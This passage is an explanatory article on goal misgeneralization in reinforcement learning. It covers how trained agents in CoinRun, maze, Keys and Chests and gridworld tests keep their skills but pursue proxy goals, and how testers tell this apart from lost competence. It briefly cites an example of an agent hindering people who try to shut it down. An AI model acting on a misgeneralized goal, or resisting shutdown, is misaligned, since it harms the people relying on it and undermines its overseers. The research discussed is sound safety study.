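# Capability robustness and goal robustness: telling a wrong goal from lost competence when a trained policy fails under distribution shift

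## Two ways to fail after a distribution shift

Capability robustness and goal robustness are two properties of systems trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and a numerical score, the reward, strengthens those that led to a high total. This training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A policy has capability robustness if it stays competent when conditions change, and goal robustness if it keeps pursuing the goal its designers intended. It can have one without the other. When a policy scores badly in new conditions, it may have lost its skills, or it may still have them but be using them for a different goal, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. AI safety researchers first drew this distinction explicitly around 2019, and the first experiments, in small video games,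 appeared two years later.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built to test how agents handle levels they have never seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and hitting any obstacle on the way is fatal. A level ends when the character dies, reaches the coin, or has played for 1,000 time steps, and only the coin earns reward. A generator builds each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. Later experiments used a version from a suite of games called Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the hazards in that version as stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and deadly chasms.

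A policy's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each one. Cobbe and colleagues drew training and test levels from the same distribution by using the same generator, with the same rules, to make new levels for the test. Policies still did worse on the test levels if they had trained on too few levels. The gap was large below 4,000 training levels and noticeable even at 16,000. In a distribution shift, the kind of situation itself changes between training and test, for example because the generator's rules change.

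In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, about six times the largest fixed set that Cobbe's group had tried. In every level, the coin was worth 10 points and lay at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through the levels, but they generally ignored the coin. They sometimes ran into it by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

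The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, so a mistake in the reward does not explain this failure. But in training, a policy that went for the coin and a policy that went for the right-hand end would have earned the same reward. Reaching the end was a proxy goal, meaning one that earned high reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal of collecting the coin. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to expect an agent to pick out the coin when nothing in its experience distinguished the coin from its location. They reply that this is exactly the difficulty, because more realistic environments will also contain proxies that track the reward throughout training and stop tracking it afterwards.

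### Robustness on two axes

The usual measure of robustness is a single number, the difference between a system's performance on and off the training distribution. Suppose that two CoinRun policies each pick up the moved coin on 30 per cent of levels, for an average of 3 points. The first dies on a saw or in a chasm on all the remaining levels, while the second reaches the far wall on every level. They have the same score, but hardly anyone who watched them play would say they had the same defect.

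Vladimir Mikulik made the general point in *2-D Robustness* (August 2019), before anyone ran the experiment. This short note grew out of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a longer report he wrote with Evan Hubinger and others about mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that themselves search for actions that serve some objective. Mikulik described two ways such a model, selected for good performance in training, might fail in a new situation. It might fail to generalize at all and break, or it might competently achieve an objective other than the one its designers trained it on. Both failures give a poor score on the designers' objective, but only a broken model has lost its capabilities.

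He proposed to treat robustness as a position on a plane, with one axis for capabilities and one for alignment, meaning how well the objective the model pursues matches its training objective. In moved-coin CoinRun, a policy that heads for the coin and gets it is high on both axes. One that heads for the coin but falls into a chasm has kept the goal and lost some skill. One that runs unharmed past the coin to the wall is high on capabilities but low on alignment. A policy that jitters on the spot is low on capabilities, but it is hard to place on the alignment axis because its behaviour gives so little sign of any goal.

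In Mikulik's two-dimensional picture, making capabilities more robust is good only insofar as the objective becomes robust to match, whereas if robustness were a single number, more would always be better. He thought that for some systems, being totally confused in a new situation might be preferable to competently pursuing the wrong objective.

The one-number view has a clear metric, but Mikulik saw no obvious way to measure either of his two axes and offered them as an intuitive framing. A commenter on the note suggested a procedure for the capability axis: infer a reward from what the system does off-distribution, train a new system until it does as well on that reward as the original, and count the training steps this takes. The number of steps would represent how much competence the original had retained. The procedure's weakness is that someone has to identify the goal before measuring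 competence.

The note was about mesa-optimizers, but the distinction does not depend on them. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, wrote there in September 2019 that he preferred to think about models whose capabilities are robust and whose goal is not. He found it much harder to be clear about whether such a model performs an internal search. The experimental work took the same approach. Koch's group did not claim that their CoinRun agents perform a search or represent a goal internally.

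### Hubinger's definitions

In November 2020 Hubinger turned the picture into a set of definitions based on the behavioural objective, a notion from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A policy's behavioural objective is the goal it appears to be optimizing, judged from what it does. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. No existing method does this perfectly, so the formal definition is an idealization. The definitions cover three properties.

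- A policy is robust if it performs well on its training objective even off the training distribution.
- It is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even off the training distribution.
- It is objective robust if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the training objective.

Hubinger uses the optimal policy in the third definition to consider how the system would behave if it never made mistakes. A policy that pursues the right goal clumsily therefore still counts as pursuing it, and its clumsiness counts as poor capability robustness. Competence is measured against the behavioural objective, not the intended one. Whether the CoinRun policy gets the coin doesn't affect its capability robustness, because its behavioural objective is roughly "reach the end of the level", and it does that well.

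A policy that is both objective robust and capability robust is robust, because it pursues the right goal effectively. The converse does not hold. A policy that always heads for the right-hand end of the level will collect any coin in its path, so a good score on some shifted levels does not prove that the goal was right. In Hubinger's wider scheme, if the training objective is good and the policy is objective robust, people can endorse the policy's behavioural objective. If the policy is also capability robust, its actual behaviour is acceptable too.

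If "perfect" inference means treating everything a policy does, including its mistakes, as evidence of its goal, then no policy can score badly on its own behavioural objective, and capability robustness is no longer distinct from goal robustness.

Koch and colleagues used a looser definition. The training reward is a function *R* that assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Objective robustness fails when the agent gets low reward after a shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other function *R′*. To keep *R′* from being trivial, they required that describing the agent as pursuing it help predict what the agent does. An agent that moves at random therefore has no behavioural objective, and a function does not count as one if it merely rewards the policy for whatever it does.

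### Why the difference seemed to matter

The original motive for the distinction was safety. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent system can cause accidents, such as when a self-driving car fails to brake, but a system that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states" and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Mikulik gave the example of an agent whose skills extend to situations in which people try to shut it down, and which might then hinder them. He matched his two failures to a pair that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already named benign and malign. A commenter on Mikulik's note added that the distinction matters for research priorities, because capability failures might well disappear as systems grow, while alignment failures might get worse.

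In CoinRun, an agent that dies and an agent that misses the coin both go without the same 10 points, so the example cannot show the difference in harm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that illustrates it better. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it is not given at the start. It receives positive reward for visiting the right next sphere and negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent crossed the obstacle-filled terrain as skilfully as before, followed the bot from sphere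 to sphere, and accumulated negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's intact skill made its result worse than having no skill. The agent's observations included its past reward, so it could have detected the problem. The intended behaviour was to abandon the bot after the first penalty and explore.

A wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence, but it doesn't necessarily. How much harm an accident can do depends on what the system controls, so a confused controller in a chemical plant may do more damage than a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal in a maze. The argument that wrong goals are worse is strongest for systems with many options, because random behaviour would seldom lead to the worst outcomes, while a system pursuing a wrong goal might seek them out.

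### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

The vocabulary took some years to settle. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues wrote of a "reward-result gap" between what a model's training optimized for and what the model appears to optimize. Mikulik wrote of capabilities and alignment, Hubinger wrote of objective robustness, and the first CoinRun paper used the term "objective robustness failures". Other writers used "inner misalignment" for much the same thing, which could confuse readers because some writers reserved that phrase for models that run an internal search. Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization". Shah and colleagues used it in the title of their 2022 paper, and Koch and colleagues adopted it in the final version of their own paper. They wanted a single term for the phenomenon that would distinguish it from reward misspecification.

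Under reward misspecification, the designers have written down the wrong reward, so the system can score highly on it while behaving in a way they didn't intend. A system whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly, even if the reward is flawless, because it pursues something else.

The newer name is now the current one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use it for an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective in unfamiliar conditions. They treat this as a special case of the wider question of how to predict from an agent's training history what it will pursue in new environments, whether or not the result counts as a failure.

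From here on, "goal robustness" means what the texts of 2019 to 2021 call objective robustness. "Goal misgeneralization" means that after the shift a policy stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Capability failure" means that the policy no longer does anything competently after the shift.

### The order of a diagnosis

To tell the two failures apart in a particular policy, an investigator has to answer five questions in order, because most of the answers depend on an earlier one.

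1. Did the score on the intended goal fall after the shift? If it held up, there is no failure to explain, although a policy with a proxy goal may still have been lucky in its test levels.
2. What is the policy now pursuing? Competence is always competence at something, so the investigator needs a candidate goal before measuring any.
3. How well does the policy pursue that goal? For CoinRun this means counting how often the agent reaches the end of the level alive.
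4. Is the policy pursuing anything at all? Some goal can be fitted to almost any behaviour after the event. An agent stuck in a corner is very good at staying in the corner.
5. Could the policy have done the intended task in the new conditions? The definition in the first CoinRun paper does not ask this. Shah and colleagues do, and where the answer is no they classify the case as a failure of capability, however purposeful the behaviour looks.

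## Designing a test that separates the intended goal from its proxies

A training score cannot distinguish the intended goal from a proxy that earned the same reward, so the test needs levels where the two goals require different behaviour and the policy can still use its skills.

### What the training has to be like

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the final version of the first CoinRun paper, gives two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test.

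Without enough diversity in the training levels, reinforcement learning tends to produce a memorized series of actions that works in those levels and fails elsewhere, which is a capability failure. A goal failure also requires a proxy, because the policy scored well in training and whatever it pursues must have been correlated with reward there. A tester therefore needs training levels that vary in everything the skills depend on but hardly vary in the one feature that separates the goal from the proxy. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the layouts and hazards varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

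The two conditions don't guarantee that the policy will learn the proxy. A policy trained only on levels with the coin at the end could still learn to go for coins. Which goal it learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions that fit the training data over others. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to win when it is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it yields reward more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for their number of descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

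A test can meet both conditions and still give different results for agents trained by the same procedure. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. They then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most navigated about as well as before. Both conditions held for all 100 agents. A test on one agent is therefore evidence about that agent, but only weak evidence about the training procedure.

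### Two mazes and a shortage of keys

Apart from CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues built three tests by modifying Procgen games. In the first, Maze I, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, which can be anywhere in the original game. They trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and ran to the corner.

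They also trained agents on mazes where the cheese was at a random spot within a region around that corner, and widened the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising. In a wide region the corner is a poor guide to the cheese, so an agent that relied on it was losing reward during training. An agent can therefore keep relying on a proxy that matches the intended goal imperfectly. The amount of variation needed to stop this differs from game to game. In CoinRun, random coin positions in just 2 per cent of the training levels made a large difference.

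CoinRun and Maze I test whether the agent pursues an object or a place, while Maze II tests whether it follows colour or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random positions. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also at random positions. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of cases (n = 102), though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

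That figure leaves out mazes in which the only way to the gem led through the red line, since an agent that touches an object on its way to another has not chosen it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often such contact happens by putting an invisible object in a maze with a yellow line. Their agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line in about 20 per cent of runs, so they counted an object as fully preferred if the agent reached it first 80 per cent of the time.

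In the third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Keys were the bottleneck in training, so collecting every key was a good way to open many chests. At test, only half the keys were useful, yet the agent went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the row of collected keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

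This case differs from the others because keys are a means to the intended goal, whereas the corner of a maze has no use of its own. The experimenters also could not state the learned goal as precisely. They describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This fairly describes what the agent did, but it gives looser predictions than "go to the upper right corner" does. For instance, we can't predict from it how far the agent would go for one more key when it has an open path to a chest.

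### One shift, several goals

A single shift can rule out the intended goal without showing which goal the agent learned instead. When Langosco's group moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ran to the end of the level, which was evidence against "get the coin". But this behavior fit both "move right" and "go to the wall", because every training level ended at a tall wall with the coin next to it.

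To separate those two, they made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right. This is good evidence for "move right" over "go to the wall", but other goals could still explain the behaviour. The character always starts at the far left, so "get as far as possible from the start" predicts the same result. Levels that start the character in the middle might separate that goal from "move right".

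The group then examined a second part of the network, the critic. In the actor-critic method they had used for training, the actor chooses the actions, and the critic guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

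In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going into an area the critic rated lower. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned the proxy "go to the wall" and the actor had learned the proxy "move right", even though the actor had learned from the critic.

A system's behavioural objective is defined by what it does, and in this network only the actor produces behaviour. The critic has no influence on the agent's moves once training is over, so "move right" is the goal to use for predicting where the trained agent will go. If training continued, the critic's estimates would again shape the actor, and "go to the wall" would become relevant. Langosco and colleagues add that a mismatch like this could lead an actor to the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

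The critic's high estimates at the end wall may instead be an outdated forecast, since the reward arrived there in every training level. In that case, the network has one goal and one faulty prediction, with no second goal involved. The experiment doesn't decide between the two descriptions, but under both, the phrase "the network's goal" is incomplete until someone specifies which part of the network it refers to and which behaviour it is supposed to predict.

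### Which ambiguities further tests can remove

The permeable wall removed an ambiguity that the moved coin had left. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity can be removed this way. They assume that the observer knows the environment and that the agent acts optimally in it. Even then, infinitely many rewards generally fit the observed behavior. They trace this to two kinds of unidentifiability, representational and experimental.

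Representational unidentifiability arises because different rewards can express the same incentives. If *R* is a reward, α is a positive number and *c* is a constant, then α*R* + *c* leads to the same optimal behaviour as *R* in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can distinguish such rewards, and Amin and Singh argue that nobody needs to, because they never lead to different behaviour.

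Amin and Singh include a further, less harmless case under this heading. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an agent does in any number of environments. They set this case aside by assuming that the agent cares about something. An investigator who isn't sure that a policy has a goal at all can't make that assumption.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those the observer has tried. Amin and Singh give the example of a grid with walls, in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little and pass through it whenever that makes the trip no longer. Both explanations predict the same moves in the original grid, but a new arrangement of walls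 shows that *y* is rewarding too. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which gives some idea of how much each square is worth.

In their notation, *K*(*E*, π) is the set of all rewards for which the observed policy π is optimal in environment *E*. After several experiments, only the rewards that belong to all of these sets remain, so a new environment can only shrink the list of candidates or leave it unchanged. If the observer can freely change the effects of the agent's actions, surprisingly few environments are enough. The observer first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent free choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds from one environment to the next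 to find where the agent switches. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will tolerate.

Real testers are limited to changes such as moving walls and coins, and some rewards may remain indistinguishable in every level they can build. Still, the distinction helps them decide which further tests to run. Further tests might resolve experimental ambiguities, such as whether the CoinRun agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level, or whether it is moving right or going to the wall. They cannot determine whether it values the end of the level at 10 points or 20, with everything else scaled to match, because that is only a difference in units. Langosco and colleagues describe the same kind of ambiguity in training, where goal misgeneralization can occur if only the test contains situations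 that distinguish the intended goal from the behavioural objective.

Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent is optimal. A trained policy makes mistakes, so an observer has to decide whether a strange action reflects a strange goal or a mistake in pursuing an ordinary one. New environments alone do not settle this, but they can help if the mistakes follow a known pattern. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this for agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly (entropy regularization). If such an agent acts on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, the observer can recover that reward up to an added constant.

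The work of Brown and Young comes closest to such a series of experiments. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then retrained copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, whose colours and shapes included one colour and two shapes that had not appeared in any training stage. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

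They then checked whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score, assuming that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So 24 scores summarize most of an agent's choices across 276 pairs, which is a much firmer basis for attributing a goal to it than a single preference for a gem over a line.

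Two of their findings can help a tester list candidate proxies. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result in Maze II. The two experiments used different mazes, colours and image sizes, so neither result is safe to treat as a general rule about such networks. The agents also kept some of their preferences from the first stage of training, even for features that the second stage did not reward, so a tester who considers only the most recent reward may leave the right proxy off the list.

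### Which levels can tell two goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formally define when a level separates a proxy from the intended goal. They write *R* for the intended goal, *R̃* for the proxy, and *V*<sup>*R*</sup>(π; θ) for the expected total reward of policy π in level θ under goal *R*, with later reward discounted.

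- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for *R̃* in that level is also optimal for *R*.
- A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for *R̃* falls short of the best possible value under *R* by more than *C*.

Whether a level distinguishes two goals therefore depends on the goals as well as the level. A CoinRun level with a moved coin distinguishes "move right" from "get the coin" but not from "go to the wall". The constant *C* sets how large a loss the difference must cause before it counts.

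Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a shift proxy-distinguishing if distinguishing levels make up a proportion α of training levels and a larger proportion β of deployment levels. They focus mainly on the case where α is close to zero and β is close to one, so a policy can follow the proxy with almost no penalty until deployment. In the original tests by Langosco's group, α was zero except in runs that mixed in some variation.

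The definitions give awkward results in some levels of even a simple maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made their own version of Maze I, with the cheese in the top left corner during most of training. Moving the cheese elsewhere does not always make a level distinguishing. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores zero on the intended goal, and the level cannot favour one goal over the other. About 7 per cent of the levels from their generator for such tests had no route to the cheese. If walls cut off the corner instead, every policy is optimal for the proxy, including ones that avoid the cheese, so the level formally counts as distinguishing. But a mouse that seeks the corner cannot get there, so an observer would learn little from its movements. A tester who wants to identify a policy's goal should make sure that the mouse can reach both the cheese and the corner.

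To tell which goal a policy was pursuing, the researchers measured its return, or total reward, separately on non-distinguishing and distinguishing levels. They also scored it on the distinguishing levels under the proxy's reward, which they had never used in training. In the cheese maze, the proxy's reward was one point the first time the mouse reached the corner. When distinguishing levels were rare in ordinary training, the policies did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they did poorly on the intended goal but well on the proxy. Low scores on both goals in the distinguishing levels would have pointed to lost skill or to a proxy that nobody had thought of.

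Keys and Chests was harder to score, because no simple reward captures an excessive preference for keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Their test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had more than it could use. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. A mouse can open at most three chests in both kinds of level, so a lower maximum cannot explain a lower return at test.

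### Targets the agent cannot see, and goals nobody chose

A test can also fail because the agent does not perceive the target in its new place. Langosco and colleagues introduce their subject with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" when it lies somewhere else. If the CoinRun agent runs past a coin in mid-level without registering it, that is poor evidence of what the agent would prefer. The critic's insensitivity to the coin is consistent with this possibility. In training, the coin gave the network no information that the end wall did not already give. Agents trained with randomly placed coins did learn to collect them, so a network of this kind can detect the coin, but the network trained only on coins at the end may never have learned to do so.

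Maze II draws its mazes at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks them to 64 by 64 for the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20 per cent of the time, so even an agent with no preference would have reached the gem more often. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, where every object was visible. Most of their agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. The preference therefore does not depend on poor visibility, but poor visibility makes the original 89 per cent an unreliable measure of its strength.

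Their next experiments cast doubt on whether the proxy was colour. The agent receives yellow as high values in the image's red and green channels and a low value in the blue, so it can find a yellow line using either red or green. On black backgrounds, roughly half the agents preferred a green line to a red one, and the rest preferred the red. That preference partly predicted how strongly they would choose a yellow gem over a red line (*R*² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that most of the apparent preference for colour came from an arbitrary choice of channel. One exception preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, and may have learned the shape after all. What a person would call "go to the yellow object" may therefore be closer to "go where the green channel is bright". A tester who describes every candidate goal in everyday terms can get a clear result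 and still name the wrong goal.

Maze II also shows that a test result is ambiguous if the designer has not settled the intended goal. The agent was rewarded in training for reaching a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attach the same condition. If the designer had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would count as goal robustness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat shape as the intended goal when they describe the experiment, but they swap the objects, so that the agent trains on a yellow diamond and later goes for a yellow line.

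The other tests avoid this difficulty because the game's own reward still applies after the shift. The agent earns reward for reaching the coin wherever it lies, and for opening a chest however many keys there are. In Maze II, neither the red line nor the yellow gem appeared in training, so the designer has to decide how the reward applies to them. Unless the designer does that before seeing what the agent does, the test can't show that the agent's preference is wrong, only that it has one.

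## Measuring what the policy can still do

Once a test has separated the intended goal from a candidate proxy, the tester needs to know how much skill the policy still has. The simplest way to find out is to sort episodes (attempts at a level) by how they ended and count each kind. The score on the intended goal can't distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal, because it falls in both cases.

### Counting outcomes in CoinRun

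Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure in CoinRun. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it misses the coin but reaches the end. They counted capability failures on training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on shifted levels, where the coin was placed at random.

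The first count therefore measures the agent's skill before the shift. It confirms that training worked, but it doesn't show how often the same agent dies once the coin has moved. The second count partly measures skill after the shift, because an agent has to cross the whole level to be counted. If an agent missed the coin and reached the end on 60 per cent of shifted levels, it had enough skill for at least those levels. The other 40 per cent would include levels where it collected the coin, died or got stuck, and the two counts don't separate these outcomes.

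The shifted levels have the same kinds of hazard as the training levels, so there is little reason to expect a large loss of skill. But two details of the game could distort the measurement of skill. Touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent that bumps into a coin halfway never faces the hazards beyond it, which lowers the number of deaths without any change in skill. An agent that runs past the coin can instead look less skilled than it is. It reaches the end wall and the episode continues, which never happened in training. If it stands there until time runs out, a tester who records only "ran out of time" will group it with agents stuck behind a crate. To tell them apart, the tester has to record whether the agent ever reached the end.

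Brown and Young counted outcomes only after the shift, including episodes in which an agent reached neither object. Their model of the agents' preferences treats "neither" as a third option that the agent can prefer to the objects, not as a capability failure. In a maze with one object, the model gives the probability of reaching it as e<sup>*v*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>*v*</sup>), where *v* is the value the agent places on the object, so *v* is zero when the agent reaches the object half the time. An agent that seeks the object but gets lost in half the mazes therefore has the same *v* as one that navigates perfectly and is indifferent to the object. This is acceptable for predicting behaviour, which was their purpose, but telling a wrong goal from lost competence also requires a separate check of navigation, such as how often the agent still finds its own training object in mazes of the same size.

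### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by computing a baseline, the rate at which an agent would capture an invisible coin.

Even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, their agents' rate of goal misgeneralization was slightly lower than the baseline for a policy that treats the coin as invisible. The obvious explanation is that the agents responded to the coin a little. More deaths on the shifted levels could also explain the lower rate, because it counts only episodes in which the agent misses the coin and still reaches the end. This second explanation works only if the baseline counts every missed coin, whether or not the agent survived. Counting deaths on the shifted levels would help to choose between the two.

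Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the 2 per cent of random coin positions that made such a difference in CoinRun was the smallest amount of variation Langosco's group tried. Larger shares reduced goal misgeneralization further. In Abdel Sadek's version of the cheese maze, ordinary training produced corner-seeking policies until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of training levels. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in Keys and Chests. In a third maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually lay under the cheese, 1 per cent was enough. Agents trained with some random coins also show how often a competent coin-seeker gets the coin. A tester can compare any other agent with both this rate and the invisible-coin baseline.

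Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained agents from 10 random seeds, kept the version of each with the best reward during training, and evaluated it on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. The team concluded that these agents got their coins by running into them on the way to the end. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

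This is a more direct test of whether an agent responds to the coin, because only the coin's visibility changes. If hiding the coin doesn't change the score, seeing it wasn't helping the agent collect it. This result is compatible with the earlier one. The two groups trained different networks with different algorithms, and one kind of agent may have been weakly attracted to the coin while the other was not. An average over 10 training runs could also mask the difference between an agent that approached coins and another that avoided them. The score counts only collected coins, so it wouldn't show whether an agent hesitated at the sight of a coin and then ran on. Langosco's group describe their agent as generally ignoring the coin completely, so any attraction was probably weak.

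### Scores below chance

The tester has to look beyond the score to find the remaining skill in CoinRun, but in the coloured-sphere task that Shah and colleagues call Cultural Transmission, the score is so low that it is evidence of skill. Similarly, a student who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false exam must know the material, since guessing would get about half right.

Shah and colleagues used MEDAL-ADR, an agent that other researchers had trained to learn from a partner. During training, the expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres. Reward depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres, not on whether it followed the partner. An additional training signal taught the network to predict the partner's relative position. In the tests, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with the expert, a random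 bot, or a bot that always took a wrong order, which they call the anti-expert. The partner stayed throughout each episode. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres.

With the expert, the agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try. With the anti-expert, it scored far below the 0 or 1 that a random policy usually earns. An agent that had forgotten how to navigate would have been very unlikely to score that low, because collecting repeated penalties required getting around the obstacles and reaching each wrong sphere.

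The anti-expert is a better test of skill than the random bot. The random bot has no consistent order, so an agent that follows it would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, and an agent that had lost its skill might get a similar score. Following the anti-expert leads to a score far below chance, but that score doesn't identify the goal, since an agent that sought out penalties would also get one. The evidence for "follow the partner" is the agent's path, which continued to match the anti-expert's. A tester could measure this by counting how often the agent went next to the sphere its partner had just visited.

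The same agent got stuck when the experimenters flipped its view, although its network hadn't changed. It would have navigated again if they had turned the image the right way up. "Lost competence" therefore describes how a policy performs in particular conditions. A separate question is whether a little more training would restore the skill under the flipped view, and Shah and colleagues base their definition of a capability on that question.

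### When the goal is partly wrong

Sorting episodes into classes works best when the agent either gets the coin or runs past it, but in Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agents' behavior differed by degree. The 14-by-14 grid has five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. Collecting an apple gives a reward of +1, and meeting a monster without a shield gives −1. If the agent has a shield, the encounter destroys both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield gives no reward, so the best policy collects shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

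The main agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, but the test episodes lasted 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, which left the main agent in a situation it had rarely or never encountered in training. It kept collecting shields skilfully when it should have been collecting apples.

To measure how far the goal of the agent trained on short episodes had gone wrong, the experimenters compared that agent with agents trained on longer episodes and with a random agent, counting the shields and apples each collected over time. The random agent served as a baseline because any agent that moves around the grid picks up some shields by accident. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the random agent's rate. The short-trained agent collected more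 shields and fewer apples than they did, but it did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present.

Each of these averages came from eight training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. A yes-or-no verdict on this agent would depend on the threshold the tester chose. The two counts are more informative because they show how the agent divided its effort between shields and apples.

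A policy can also pursue the intended goal in some parts of an environment but not in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their mouse on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, changing only the position of the cheese. Some policies reached the cheese when it was in one part of the maze and failed when it was elsewhere. That part grew when more of the training levels had the cheese away from its usual position. Averaging over all positions would give such a policy a middling score. A policy that found the cheese half the time at every position would get a similar score, but its failures would suggest unreliable skill more than a wrong goal.

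### A common scale

Outcome counts are hard to compare between games because reaching the end of a CoinRun level and collecting shields are measured in different units and differ in difficulty. Shah and colleagues defined a unitless measure for another experiment, Tree Gridworld.

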